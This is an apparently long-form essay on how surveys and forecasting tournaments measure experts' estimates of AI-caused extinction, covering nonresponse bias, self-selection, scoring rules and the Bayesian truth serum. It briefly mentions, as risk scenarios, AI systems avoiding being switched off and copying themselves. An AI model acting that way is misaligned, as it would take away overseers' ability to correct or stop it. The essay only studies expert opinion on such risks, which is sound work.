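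Chance is another possible explanation, and all of these explanations can be true at once. The surveys had 44 and 75 respondents, and answers spread across almost the whole range from 0% to 100%, so the averages depend heavily on who happened to reply. Giving the same people both questionnaires would have separated the effect of the wording from the effect of the sample, but nobody did this.

Bensinger's result doesn't look like an outlier today. In February 2026, 59 people attending an invitation-only summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The question covered all causes, not only AI, and the organisers published answers only from people who agreed to share them. One reader complained that the organisers had mostly invited people from one cluster of opinion within AI safety.

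### Comparing unnamed and attributed estimates

If fear of looking foolish pushes public estimates down, people should give higher figures when nobody will publish their names. Michael Aird, a researcher who kept a database of published estimates of existential risk, tested this in the comments under Bensinger's results. He compared the survey results with about 15 earlier estimates, from named individuals and from groups, and found that they ranked roughly fourth highest. They were well above the figures from Carlsmith, Ord and Christiano, but below those from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, and the researcher Buck Shlegeris.

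Bensinger's survey withheld names and produced high estimates, which fits the idea that people shade their public estimates downward. But Aird pointed out that three earlier surveys had also withheld names and produced notably lower answers. These were a 2008 poll at a conference on global catastrophic risks, with a median of 5% for human extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100; a survey of machine learning researchers at large, also with a median of 5%; and the survey by Clarke and colleagues. So only one of the four surveys gave the expected result. Aird considered the possibility that the other three were noise and that people do still lower the estimates they give under their own names, but said this felt like an explanation made up after the fact.

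Another commenter replied that only the survey by Clarke and colleagues was a fair comparison, because the 2008 poll was too old and machine learning researchers reason very differently about the subject. The survey's median of 10% is the same as Ord's published estimate and twice Carlsmith's, though Ord's covers a century and Carlsmith's only one kind of catastrophe by 2070. This comparison gives little sign of shading, but the survey's answer list may have pulled the median below what respondents privately believed.

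The same commenter had noticed the effect in himself. In two conversations with people he expected to be put off by high figures, he unintentionally gave unusually low probabilities that transformative AI would arrive within ten years, and noticed only afterwards. These were again forecasts of arrival rather than of catastrophe. He admitted that estimates vary naturally, but thought that a consistent drift in one direction suggested bias. He also remembered feeling uneasy, in an August 2020 survey, about assigning 65% to things that he expected reputable colleagues to put at 10%. He gave his real figures anyway because he believed the survey was anonymous. His account shows how the pressure might work and that confidentiality can sometimes relieve it, but not how common this is.

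Bensinger let respondents leave out their employer, which made them harder for readers to identify. On the question about intentions, the 16 who did so and gave single numbers had a mean of 45% and a median of 35%, while the 27 who named an employer had a mean of 37% and a median of 30%. Bensinger didn't make this comparison himself, but the answers he published allow it. The difference is in the direction shading would produce, but it is small for answers that ranged from 2% to 98%, and some of the 16 may have worked at MIRI.

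Public estimates can also be low because of who volunteers them, even if nobody understates their own. Bensinger suspected that optimists were unusually likely to publish numbers. So few people had done so that an optimist could have gone first by chance, which could have encouraged other optimists and made pessimists hesitate. A person who publishes a high estimate also has to spend more time defending it and may worry about causing a panic. Bensinger added that people who trust society to handle AI well will tend to trust it to handle public discussion of AI well, so they see less harm in speaking.

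Aird's forecasts suggest that the published estimates were a poor guide to what Bensinger's respondents would say. He had collected many public estimates, but before seeing the results he predicted a mean of 14% and a median of 6% on the research question. The actual figures were 30% and 20%, even though fewer of the respondents came from MIRI than he had expected.

Aird's own answer to the research question was about 4%. He specified that this was his all-things-considered estimate, which took other people's views into account. One reader proposed that future surveys ask for both this and an independent impression, based on the respondent's own reasoning alone, and expected the all-things-considered estimates to lie closer together. Deference to others' views also makes shading harder to test for. Less expert respondents may defer to what they take to be the expert consensus. If experts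 have been understating their views in public, these respondents will sincerely believe a figure that is too low, and an anonymous survey would record it as honest opinion.

A more direct test would compare respondents' confidential answers with any estimates they had published. Bensinger had the names needed for this, but he removed them to protect the people who gave them, so readers of his results can't run the test.

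### Which way to correct for self-selection

Even if AI safety researchers answered a survey candidly, it would be unclear how much weight to give their answers. Carlsmith didn't think they were in the same position as the IPCC's climate scientists, partly because of "strong selection effects". A commenter under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* first argued that if worried people choose to work on AI safety, outsiders should lower the field's estimates, then added that it was unclear whether to adjust them up or down.

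Suppose 1,000 people study the same evidence, which supports an estimate of 10%. Random errors lead half of them to 5% and half to 15%, and only the people who say 15% go into AI safety. The field's average is then 15%, and outsiders should lower it to 10%.

In a second example, 100 of the 1,000 people have noticed a real warning sign, which supports an estimate of 40%. The other 900 have missed it and say 5%. If the 100 go into AI safety, the field's average is 40%, and the average of all 1,000 people is 8.5%. An outsider who lowers the field's estimate toward 8.5% moves away from the better answer. In both examples, worried people chose the field and everyone else is calmer, so an outsider can't tell from self-selection alone which example is closer to reality.

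Surveys that measure knowledge as well as concern have the same difficulty. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worry because the arguments are good, or people who already worry may be the ones who learn them, while sceptics find the premise silly and stop reading.

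A record of successful predictions would help settle this. Carlsmith said he would raise his estimate if people who had correctly predicted catastrophes of this broad type decades in advance gave the risk a higher probability than he did. He said he would also raise it if a body of experts as large and established as climate scientists reached a higher figure using models comparable in quality to climate models.

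Without such a record, an organisation like 80,000 Hours can reasonably publish a lower figure than the researchers it describes. One participant noted that some scientific fields are in poor health, and that a careers charity might investigate one and decide that its researchers were wrong about the risk. But he wanted 80,000 Hours to make that argument openly and report the disagreement, so that readers would know the 1–10% was its own judgment. Bensinger liked the point about self-selection but thought it could excuse only a modest gap. He thought that if four in five specialists really did put the risk above 10%, many of them far above it, and the credible range stopped at 10%, something would have to be seriously wrong with the field.

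## Surveys of AI researchers and the people who do not answer

AI Impacts surveys machine learning researchers in general rather than AI safety specialists. Katja Grace, who leads the group, has run the survey four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with nearly identical questions. Newspapers that report a 5% chance of extinction "according to AI researchers" are usually quoting her results. The main reason to doubt these results is that most of the people she invites never answer.

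### One risk, four wordings

In October 2023 Grace's team invited about 20,000 people to take a survey. These were everyone the team could contact who had published in the previous year at five large AI conferences or in one leading journal. The team offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work and sent repeated reminders. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2,778 people took part, or 15% of those contacted. The 2022 survey had covered two conferences and received 738 responses, or 17%.

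Every respondent got a question about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to assume that someone will eventually build such machines, and they divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also got one of three randomly assigned questions that asked directly about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

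| What the 2023 question asked about | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, because humans can't control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same from future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

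Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall, but respondents' median estimate for it was twice as high. The difference is smaller than it looks, because many people answered exactly 5% or 10%, and a few changed answers can move the median from one to the other. The shares of respondents who answered at least 10% differ by only four percentage points.

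The mean answer to the general question about AI advances was 16.2%, more than three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures.

### A median that doubled

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026, under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio summarised the risk answers in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%, then removed people whom they had invited by mistake. On the general question the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across all three direct questions, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The lowest quarter gave 1% or less, according to Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*

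The median doubled in 14 months because a small increase in the share of respondents giving at least 10% took that share past one half. If the three direct questions from 2023 are pooled in the same way, the share was already about 47%, and it then rose by four or five points. The response rate also fell by a third, so some of the change could come from who answered.

Portfolio reports that the survey probably also underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less in the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey.

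### Refusing and dropping out

Of the 2,778 people who answered any part of the 2023 survey, 2,650 (95%) finished it. Some critics suspected that sceptics quit in disgust when they reached the questions about extinction, but at most 5% of respondents can have done so. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace calculates that even if the 5% who left were the least worried, and the least worried 5% of those who remained skipped the extinction question, the true median would be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

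The suspicion is more plausible for 2022, when only 536 of 738 people (73%) finished the survey. If the 202 who left were all less worried than everyone else, the median for all 738 would be near the 31st percentile of the finishers' answers. Between the two surveys, the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%, even though ChatGPT had come out and several famous researchers had started to warn about AI. Such a fall would be expected if sceptics had quit the 2022 survey but finished the next one. This is weak evidence, because the median was 5% both times and opinions may have changed for other reasons.

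Far more people refuse at the start. Grace's invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Recipients might still have guessed that the survey covered risk, because the email named the researchers' affiliations and linked to earlier surveys. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford University and MIRI, and each version got a response rate of 8–9% before reminders. She says this wasn't a careful experiment.

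About 15% of the people who looked at the questions in the 2023 survey left without answering any. They could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Roughly 500 people could therefore have refused because of what they read, while more than 15,000 never looked at the questions.

The team also looked up demographic details for a large number of non-respondents. Women were about two-thirds as likely to take part as the average invitee, and those who did expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to take part, and those who did gave higher estimates of the risk. Giving women's answers more weight to correct for this would lower the estimates slightly, while doing the same for people who studied in Asia would raise them. But people of the same sex, education and seniority can disagree completely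 about extinction, so demographic details can't establish what the non-respondents think about it.

Grace's strongest argument is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Only about 10% of all respondents described the subject as a particular interest. The result therefore doesn't depend on AI safety enthusiasts being more likely to respond. It could still depend on confident sceptics not responding, since excluding enthusiasts doesn't correct for missing sceptics.

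### Three researchers who had doubts

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey's questions and declined to answer them. He told *Scientific American*, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected in particular to questions that required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts.

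The absence of people like Dietterich could bias the results, but the assumption he objected to doesn't explain the high estimates. It appears only in the question about long-run outcomes, and more people gave at least 10% in response to the three direct questions about extinction.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that the survey attracted junior people, who get less email, and people who were keen to be heard. Among those who replied, seniority made little difference to the estimates. Mitchell also complained that AI Impacts leaves out the main conferences on AI ethics. A higher response rate wouldn't fix this, because researchers who publish only at those conferences aren't invited.

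Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and later regretted it. He thought the questions encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, and distracted from more urgent problems. His answers are in the data, so the survey's respondents include at least one of its critics.

Grace replied that the public should know whether most AI researchers consider the risk a real concern, and that at least one survey should ask. Some critics also pointed to her funding from organisations linked to effective altruism. She answered that she had written one of the best pieces arguing against the view that AI will drive humanity extinct. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she adds that much of the money goes to respondents to raise the response rate and so reduce bias, which would be an odd way to spend it if she secretly wanted that bias.

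### How far the silent majority could move the result

Suppose that 15% of the people invited respond and that 40% of them put the risk at 10% or more, close to the lowest figures from 2023. Let *t* be the unknown share of non-respondents who would also say at least 10%. The share among everyone invited is then

0.15 × 0.40 + 0.85 × *t*

The share of everyone invited who would say 10% or more is between 6%, if no non-respondents would say so, and 91%, if all of them would. The gap of 85 percentage points is exactly the share of people who didn't respond, so it doesn't depend on what the respondents say. Sending ten times as many invitations wouldn't narrow it unless a larger fraction of people replied. In the 2024 figures, 10% of people responded and 51% of those gave at least 10%, so the bounds are about 5% and 95%.

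If more than half of the people invited to a survey do not answer, the median has no useful bounds. The true median could be 0% if all the nonrespondents consider catastrophe impossible, or 100% if they all consider it certain.

Nobody believes either extreme, so narrowing the range requires assumptions about why people don't reply. If most of them are busy, and busyness is unrelated to their views, *t* is also 40% and so is the total. In 2024 AI Impacts gave non-respondents a link to explain their refusal. Only 12 people used it, and two mentioned concerns about the effects of such research. Grace thinks opinion might explain at most about 10% of refusals. If 10% of non-respondents stayed away because they think the risk is below 10%, and the others resemble the respondents, the total falls only from 40% to 37%. If half stayed away for that reason, it falls to 23%.

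Another approach is to ask how much likelier worried people would have to be to respond. Here "worried" means putting the risk at 10% or more:

| Worried people who respond | Other people who respond | Worried share of everyone invited |
|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | 21% | 57% |
| 15% | 15% | 40% |
| 24% | 12% | 25% |
| 33% | 11% | 18% |
| 60% | 10% | 10% |

All five rows produce the same survey result. If only 10% of the researchers emailed were worried, three in five of them would have had to answer, compared with one in ten of the others.

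A small difference in response rates could move the survey's 5% median. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability of at least 5%. If these people were 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, the median among everyone invited would be below 5%. The ratio would have to be more than four for three-quarters of those invited to be below 5%. The survey therefore supports the claim that a sizeable minority of AI researchers take the risk seriously much better than it supports any particular median.

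Higher ratios do occur when people know the subject in advance. The Harvard audience surveyed in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* had come to hear Nate Soares discuss *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its mean estimate before the talk was 50.5%. Beforehand, 93% of the audience also agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Other polls using the same wording found that 70% of American voters agreed in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024.

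If 70% of the public agreed, the audience would reach 93% only if people who agreed were almost six times as likely as others to come and complete the survey. Starting from the undergraduates' 40%, the ratio is about 20. Both ratios may be too high, because opinions could have changed by March 2026 and only four of the 89 people in the sample were undergraduates. Still, they show how strongly a title can affect who attends. Grace's invitation hid the subject and offered money, so a ratio above three would be surprising. If worried researchers were between one and three times as likely to respond as others, the true share of researchers giving at least 10% would be between 18% and 40%.

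### Naming a worry and giving a number

In a survey with a very different design, a team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?", and let them answer in their own words. According to Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk. Malicious use was the most common concern, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

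The 3.4% is a narrow count. In two related categories, 4.0% of answers concerned keeping AI aligned with human values or under control, and 1.0% concerned people losing agency or meaning because of automation. The categories add up to well over 100%, so some answers fell into more than one. Together, these three cover between 4% and 8.4% of answers, so catastrophe is a minority concern even at the upper end.

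The UCL survey had an even lower response rate, 4% according to AI Impacts, which adds that the team excluded about a fifth of completed surveys. Grace runs the rival survey, so she has a reason to point this out. But at a 4% response rate, without assumptions about the people who did not answer, the share of invited researchers who hold a given view could fall anywhere in a range 96 percentage points wide.

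Suppose every AI researcher put the chance of extinction at 10% and the chance of an election decided by fake videos at 80%. Asked what worries them most, they could all say fake videos. The UCL team would then count no mentions of extinction, while AI Impacts would report a median of 10%. People tend to answer an open question with the worry that comes to mind first, which depends on how likely, how soon and how familiar a danger is. Their answers give little information about how likely they think their second worry is.

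Asking people directly has the opposite weakness. It produces estimates from people who might never have thought about the subject otherwise, and it implies that the danger is worth estimating.

In 2024, 83% of AI Impacts respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next 30 years, compared with 46% and 43% for two scenarios involving powerful AI with the wrong goals. Researchers also put misinformation first in UCL's survey, but the AI Impacts list let them express concern about several dangers at once.

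Researchers' levels of worry and probability estimates don't show what they want done. In the 2024 survey, 34% said faster AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and another 34% said slower progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two questions are too different to show how much opinion has changed.

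### Do researchers have a number to report?

Dietterich doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". If he is right, many may have no stable probability in mind and give whatever number the question prompts.

The answers partly support this objection. In 2023, respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome a mean probability of 9% when they divided 100% among five outcomes. Half of the same pool answered a general question about extinction or disempowerment, and their mean was 16.2%. One would expect the first question to produce the higher figure, because "extremely bad" is the broader category and the question already assumes very powerful AI. Dividing 100% five ways probably encourages people to give every outcome a little, while a direct question focuses their attention on a single disaster.

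Forecasts of when AI will arrive vary even more. In 2024 the respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be automated only by 2098. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close together. AI Impacts has found similar gaps in every survey and can't fully explain them.

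The most extreme example comes from an experiment on the general public that Grace discusses. Researchers told some people the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked them for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were almost a million times lower than those of people asked for a percentage. Grace doubts that this explains her results, because AI researchers work with numbers and someone who means 0.0001% is more likely to type 0% or 1% than 5%. She also notes that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher figures. If the typical 5% were a confused way of writing a tiny number, those researchers should give lower figures.

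Many AI researchers have had little contact with the arguments about catastrophe risk. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine learning papers, and 111 responded. One question asked about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. Most respondents (63%) had never heard of it or knew only the name. The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, but its table of results shows that 37% claimed to know at least a little about it. By either figure, most respondents were unfamiliar with the idea, and the least familiar respondents were also the least concerned. The survey may overstate familiarity among AI researchers generally, because Field also invited researchers from an AI safety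 fellowship, who made up most of the safety researchers among the 111.

About 77% of Field's respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since a danger can be both real and exaggerated. But if the survey had included only one of the statements, these people would have been counted simply as concerned or as skeptical.

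At Harvard, an hour of discussion moved many estimates. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine chose a higher range afterwards and none chose a lower one. Of the ten who rated their familiarity as expert, eight kept the same range. The groups are small, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker even on an anonymous form. Still, the pattern suggests that people new to the subject change their estimates easily, and most researchers in the AI Impacts surveys have never thought about it at length. If one of them gives 5% on one form and 15% on another, the wording alone may explain the difference.

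## A forecasting tournament and methods for obtaining candid answers

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose researchers include the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought specialists together with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about events up to two years ahead. FRI offered prizes and asked participants for four months of their time, whereas AI Impacts asks researchers for about 15 minutes. Many participants knew each other only by username. If careless guessing or fear for one's reputation explained most of the spread in estimates, these conditions should have narrowed it, but they didn't.

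### The 2022 tournament

About half of the tournament's 169 participants were superforecasters. The others were specialists in AI, nuclear war, biology, climate or general existential risk. Two analysts sorted the applicants by their publications and work history. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* describes a four-stage process that rewarded accurate predictions and written arguments that made other people's predictions more accurate. Participants forecast first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only specialists, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's work.

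The tournament defined extinction as the human population falling below 5,000, and catastrophe as more than 10% of humanity dying within five years.

| Median estimate for 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The last row covers only AI specialists. Their median was about eight times the superforecasters' but still below the 5% or 10% that AI Impacts found. Different definitions may explain part of that gap. AI Impacts asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment, whereas a tournament participant who expected machines to rule a billion surviving humans could not count that outcome.

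According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, despite prizes for persuading others. Several participants described the discussion in comments under the announcement. Feedback on a forecast could take more than a week, by which time one of them had forgotten the details, and many notes looked hastily written. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions. He also noticed no substantial machine learning expertise among the specialists he met, though he met only a fraction of them.

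About 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The specialists were also more likely to drop out (51%, compared with 19%). One commenter suggested an untested explanation, which is that spending months arguing with strangers about the end of the world is more unusual for an academic than for a superforecaster, so the specialists who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas.

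*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how much long-range AI risk the other participants would report. Kuran's account of social pressure would predict the opposite error, because people who hide their fears when everyone around them seems calm should expect others to give low figures. The believers' mistake looks more like the common tendency to assume that others share one's views, although the other participants could also have understated how much risk they saw.

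In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander considered whether the superforecasters gave low estimates of extinction risk because nobody can collect a prize after extinction. He doubted it, partly because most of the prizes were for other things and partly because they had so little to gain from a low estimate. If estimates of 3% and 0.4% start out equally likely to be right, humanity's survival to 2100 raises the probability that the lower one is right from 50% to only 50.7%.

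Alexander had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%. In response to the tournament, he lowered his estimate to 20–25%, which was as far as he could honestly go. As a compromise, he considered acting on the experts' figure while still telling people his own, so that nobody would count the experts' opinion twice. A public list of all-things-considered estimates is open to this double counting, since many of its entries may depend on the same few sources.

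### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people, and only on AI risk. It recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and asked them to find out why they disagreed. FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population under a million or the world economy under $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

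At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median worried participant put it at 25%. Eight weeks later the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Six of the worried participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. The two sides remained far apart even though the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median worried participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

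Participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. FRI calculated that the answer would shrink a typical gap between participants' forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

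Changing the question reduced the gap between the groups far more. When FRI asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the population and very low human well-being, the worried group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. On the narrower question about 2100, the worried group's final figure had been about 170 times the sceptics'. Both groups thought that AI would probably surpass people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

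Several of the sceptics objected to the impression that they had nothing to worry about, which a reader would get from the 0.12% figure alone. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought a 1% chance of losing most of humanity should prompt the same policies as a 25% chance.

One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. FRI thinks participants would mainly treat such a shift as a sign of surprising new evidence, but accepts that they might also just be following their group. Either way, a community's estimates could move together without anyone misreporting a belief.

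This study had a selection problem of its own, because staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for it, referred some of the worried participants. Rosenberg (2025) later presented the work in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* as exploring the limits of this kind of collaboration.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) scored the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to have known answers. Both the specialists and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The specialists had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the specialists had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%, according to FRI's *What did forecasters get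 right and wrong*. In a 2026 report on forecasts of AI research, FRI wrote that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

These errors seem to support the more worried group, but it is hard to infer from them whose estimates of extinction risk are better. When FRI asked the superforecasters to assume that AGI would exist by 2070, their median for extinction from AI rose from 0.38% to 1%. So even if they had foreseen much faster progress, their estimate would probably still have been about a third of the specialists' 3%. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters were also about as accurate as specialists answering in their own fields, and FRI found no significant correlation between a person's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

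### Money, status and selection

One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum attributed the gap between the groups to motive, arguing that AI safety workers have a giant incentive to exaggerate the danger because their jobs and status depend on it. Others replied that someone who wanted to be rich and famous would hardly choose AI safety, and that people with these skills can easily find other work. There was also some doubt about how many of the tournament's specialists worked on AI safety.

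The most useful reply was that the explanation is too easy to adapt to other motives and subjects. One could equally argue that people who build AI gain from public calm, since their profits and reputations suffer if the public thinks they are endangering everyone. One could also tell the same story about nuclear experts and nuclear war. The explanation therefore needs evidence that people with the motive answer differently from similar people without it.

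The tournament has some indirect evidence on this. In percentage points, the two groups differed most on AI, as the theory about AI salaries would suggest. But the specialists' median for extinction from nuclear war was 0.55%, more than seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%, and the ratio for AI was similar. Participants with higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear war and biological threats. An AI researcher's salary doesn't depend on nuclear war, so this pattern suggests a general difference in how people judge unprecedented dangers. It could also fit a broader theory that specialists of every kind exaggerate the risks in their own subject.

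Self-selection tends to raise estimates among AI safety researchers, and it could also lower the superforecasters' median. One participant in the forum discussion pointed out that forecasters who become convinced of the danger may leave forecasting to work on AI safety.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere thinks that arguments pass through a similar filter. In a January 2023 essay on his own scepticism, he wrote that a small and intelligent community had spent a lot of time producing convincing arguments for danger from AI, while no community had put the same effort into arguments against it. Suppose there are ten good arguments on each side, and people have found eight for danger but only two against. Someone who reads everything and weighs it fairly will still see four times as many arguments for danger. If that person's friends and colleagues read the same material, their agreement will make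 the person more confident even though it adds no evidence.

Sempere's argument gives a reason to discount high estimates within the safety community, but it doesn't show by how much. The literature would also be lopsided if the danger were real and most people who studied it closely came to agree that it was. It would help to pay capable people to build the strongest case against the danger and see whether informed readers lower their estimates. The 2023 project came fairly close to this. Its worried group lowered its median by five points, though half of those who lowered their estimates cited public events rather than arguments.

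### Why nobody can pay out on extinction

All these figures depend on people writing down what they believe. For ordinary forecasts, an organiser can encourage this with a proper scoring rule, a payment formula under which an honest answer earns the most on average. One such rule pays $100 × (1 − *e*²), where *e* is the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is 20% and states *p* expects to receive

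20 × (1 − (1 − *p*)²) + 80 × (1 − *p*²)

dollars. This is highest, at $84, when *p* is 0.2. If the event is human extinction, the first term disappears, because nobody will be left to pay or to spend the money. The second term is highest when *p* is zero. The forecaster then expects $80 for claiming that extinction is impossible and $76.80 for telling the truth.

Lehmann (2024) gives a business version of the problem in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*. A manager asks an employee how likely the company is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay afterwards for accuracy. The employee does best by saying zero, since a bankrupt company won't pay.

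A bet can avoid this if the sceptic pays first. Suppose he pays $100 today, and the worried person promises to return $200 in ten years if humanity still exists. Ignoring interest, she expects to profit only if she thinks the chance of extinction within ten years is above 50%. But someone who needs cash might also accept, so taking the bet isn't clear evidence that a person expects extinction.

### Paying people to predict each other

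Reciprocal scoring scores forecasters against other forecasters' answers, which the organiser can check at once, rather than against an unknowable outcome. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed it in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* specifically for dangers like extinction. An organiser randomly assigns skilled forecasters to two teams and pays each team for predicting the other's median answer. If each team's members expect the other team to study the question carefully and look for the truth, their best strategy is to do the same.

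Suppose the payment is $100 minus $1 for every squared percentage point of error. Anna privately believes the risk is 10%, but she thinks the other team's median is equally likely to be 2% or 6%. If she answers 4%, she is two points off in either case and receives $96. If she answers 10%, she is off by eight points or four and receives $60 on average. She therefore expects to earn more by not reporting her own belief, unless she thinks careful people on the other team will come to share it.

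In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method on questions whose answers could later be checked. They recruited 1,284 people online for ten forecasting tasks and told those in the reciprocal group that they would earn the most by predicting what superforecasters would say. This group was about as accurate as people scored against the real outcomes, and both were more accurate than a control group. Lehmann points out that participants may have seen the superforecasters' answers as a good proxy for the truth, which would have given them a stronger reason to be honest than a team of equals would. The experiment also didn't show whether experts would reveal private information that they doubted the other group had.

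FRI used the idea in the 2022 tournament, where participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted other people's. The participants who predicted others best gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every cause. FRI is exploring whether skill at predicting others is an early sign of good long-range judgment. The finding may not reflect better judgment, because someone whose views are close to the typical participant's can predict the others just by assuming they agree.

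Reciprocal scoring was designed to encourage effort and accuracy, but it can't expose a shared habit of understatement. If every forecaster believes the risk is 20% but expects the others to report 5% for appearances, everyone scores best by predicting 5%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec of MIT wanted a method that would protect people who think they hold a minority view. In *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (2004), he proposed asking everyone for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted.

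Imagine asking AI researchers whether they put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. They all predict that 15% of their colleagues will say yes, but 30% do. Each person who said yes scores

ln(0.30 / 0.15) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

while those who said no score ln(0.70 / 0.85), or about −0.19. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions, so nobody gains by deliberately predicting too low.

The method rewards honesty because people reasonably treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. A researcher who is privately worried has her own worry as evidence that worried researchers exist. She will expect them to be more common than her calmer colleagues predict, so she will expect "yes" to score well even if she thinks most people will say no. In theory, the method works best in the situation Kuran described, where many people hold a view that each believes to be rare.

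The theory requires a large group whose members start from similar assumptions, and the serum works with categories instead of exact probabilities. A group can also earn as much or more by coordinating on dishonest answers. Because the formula is hard to explain, most experiments have just told people that honesty will earn them the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and notes that the claim may be untrue, since it holds only if everyone else is honest too.

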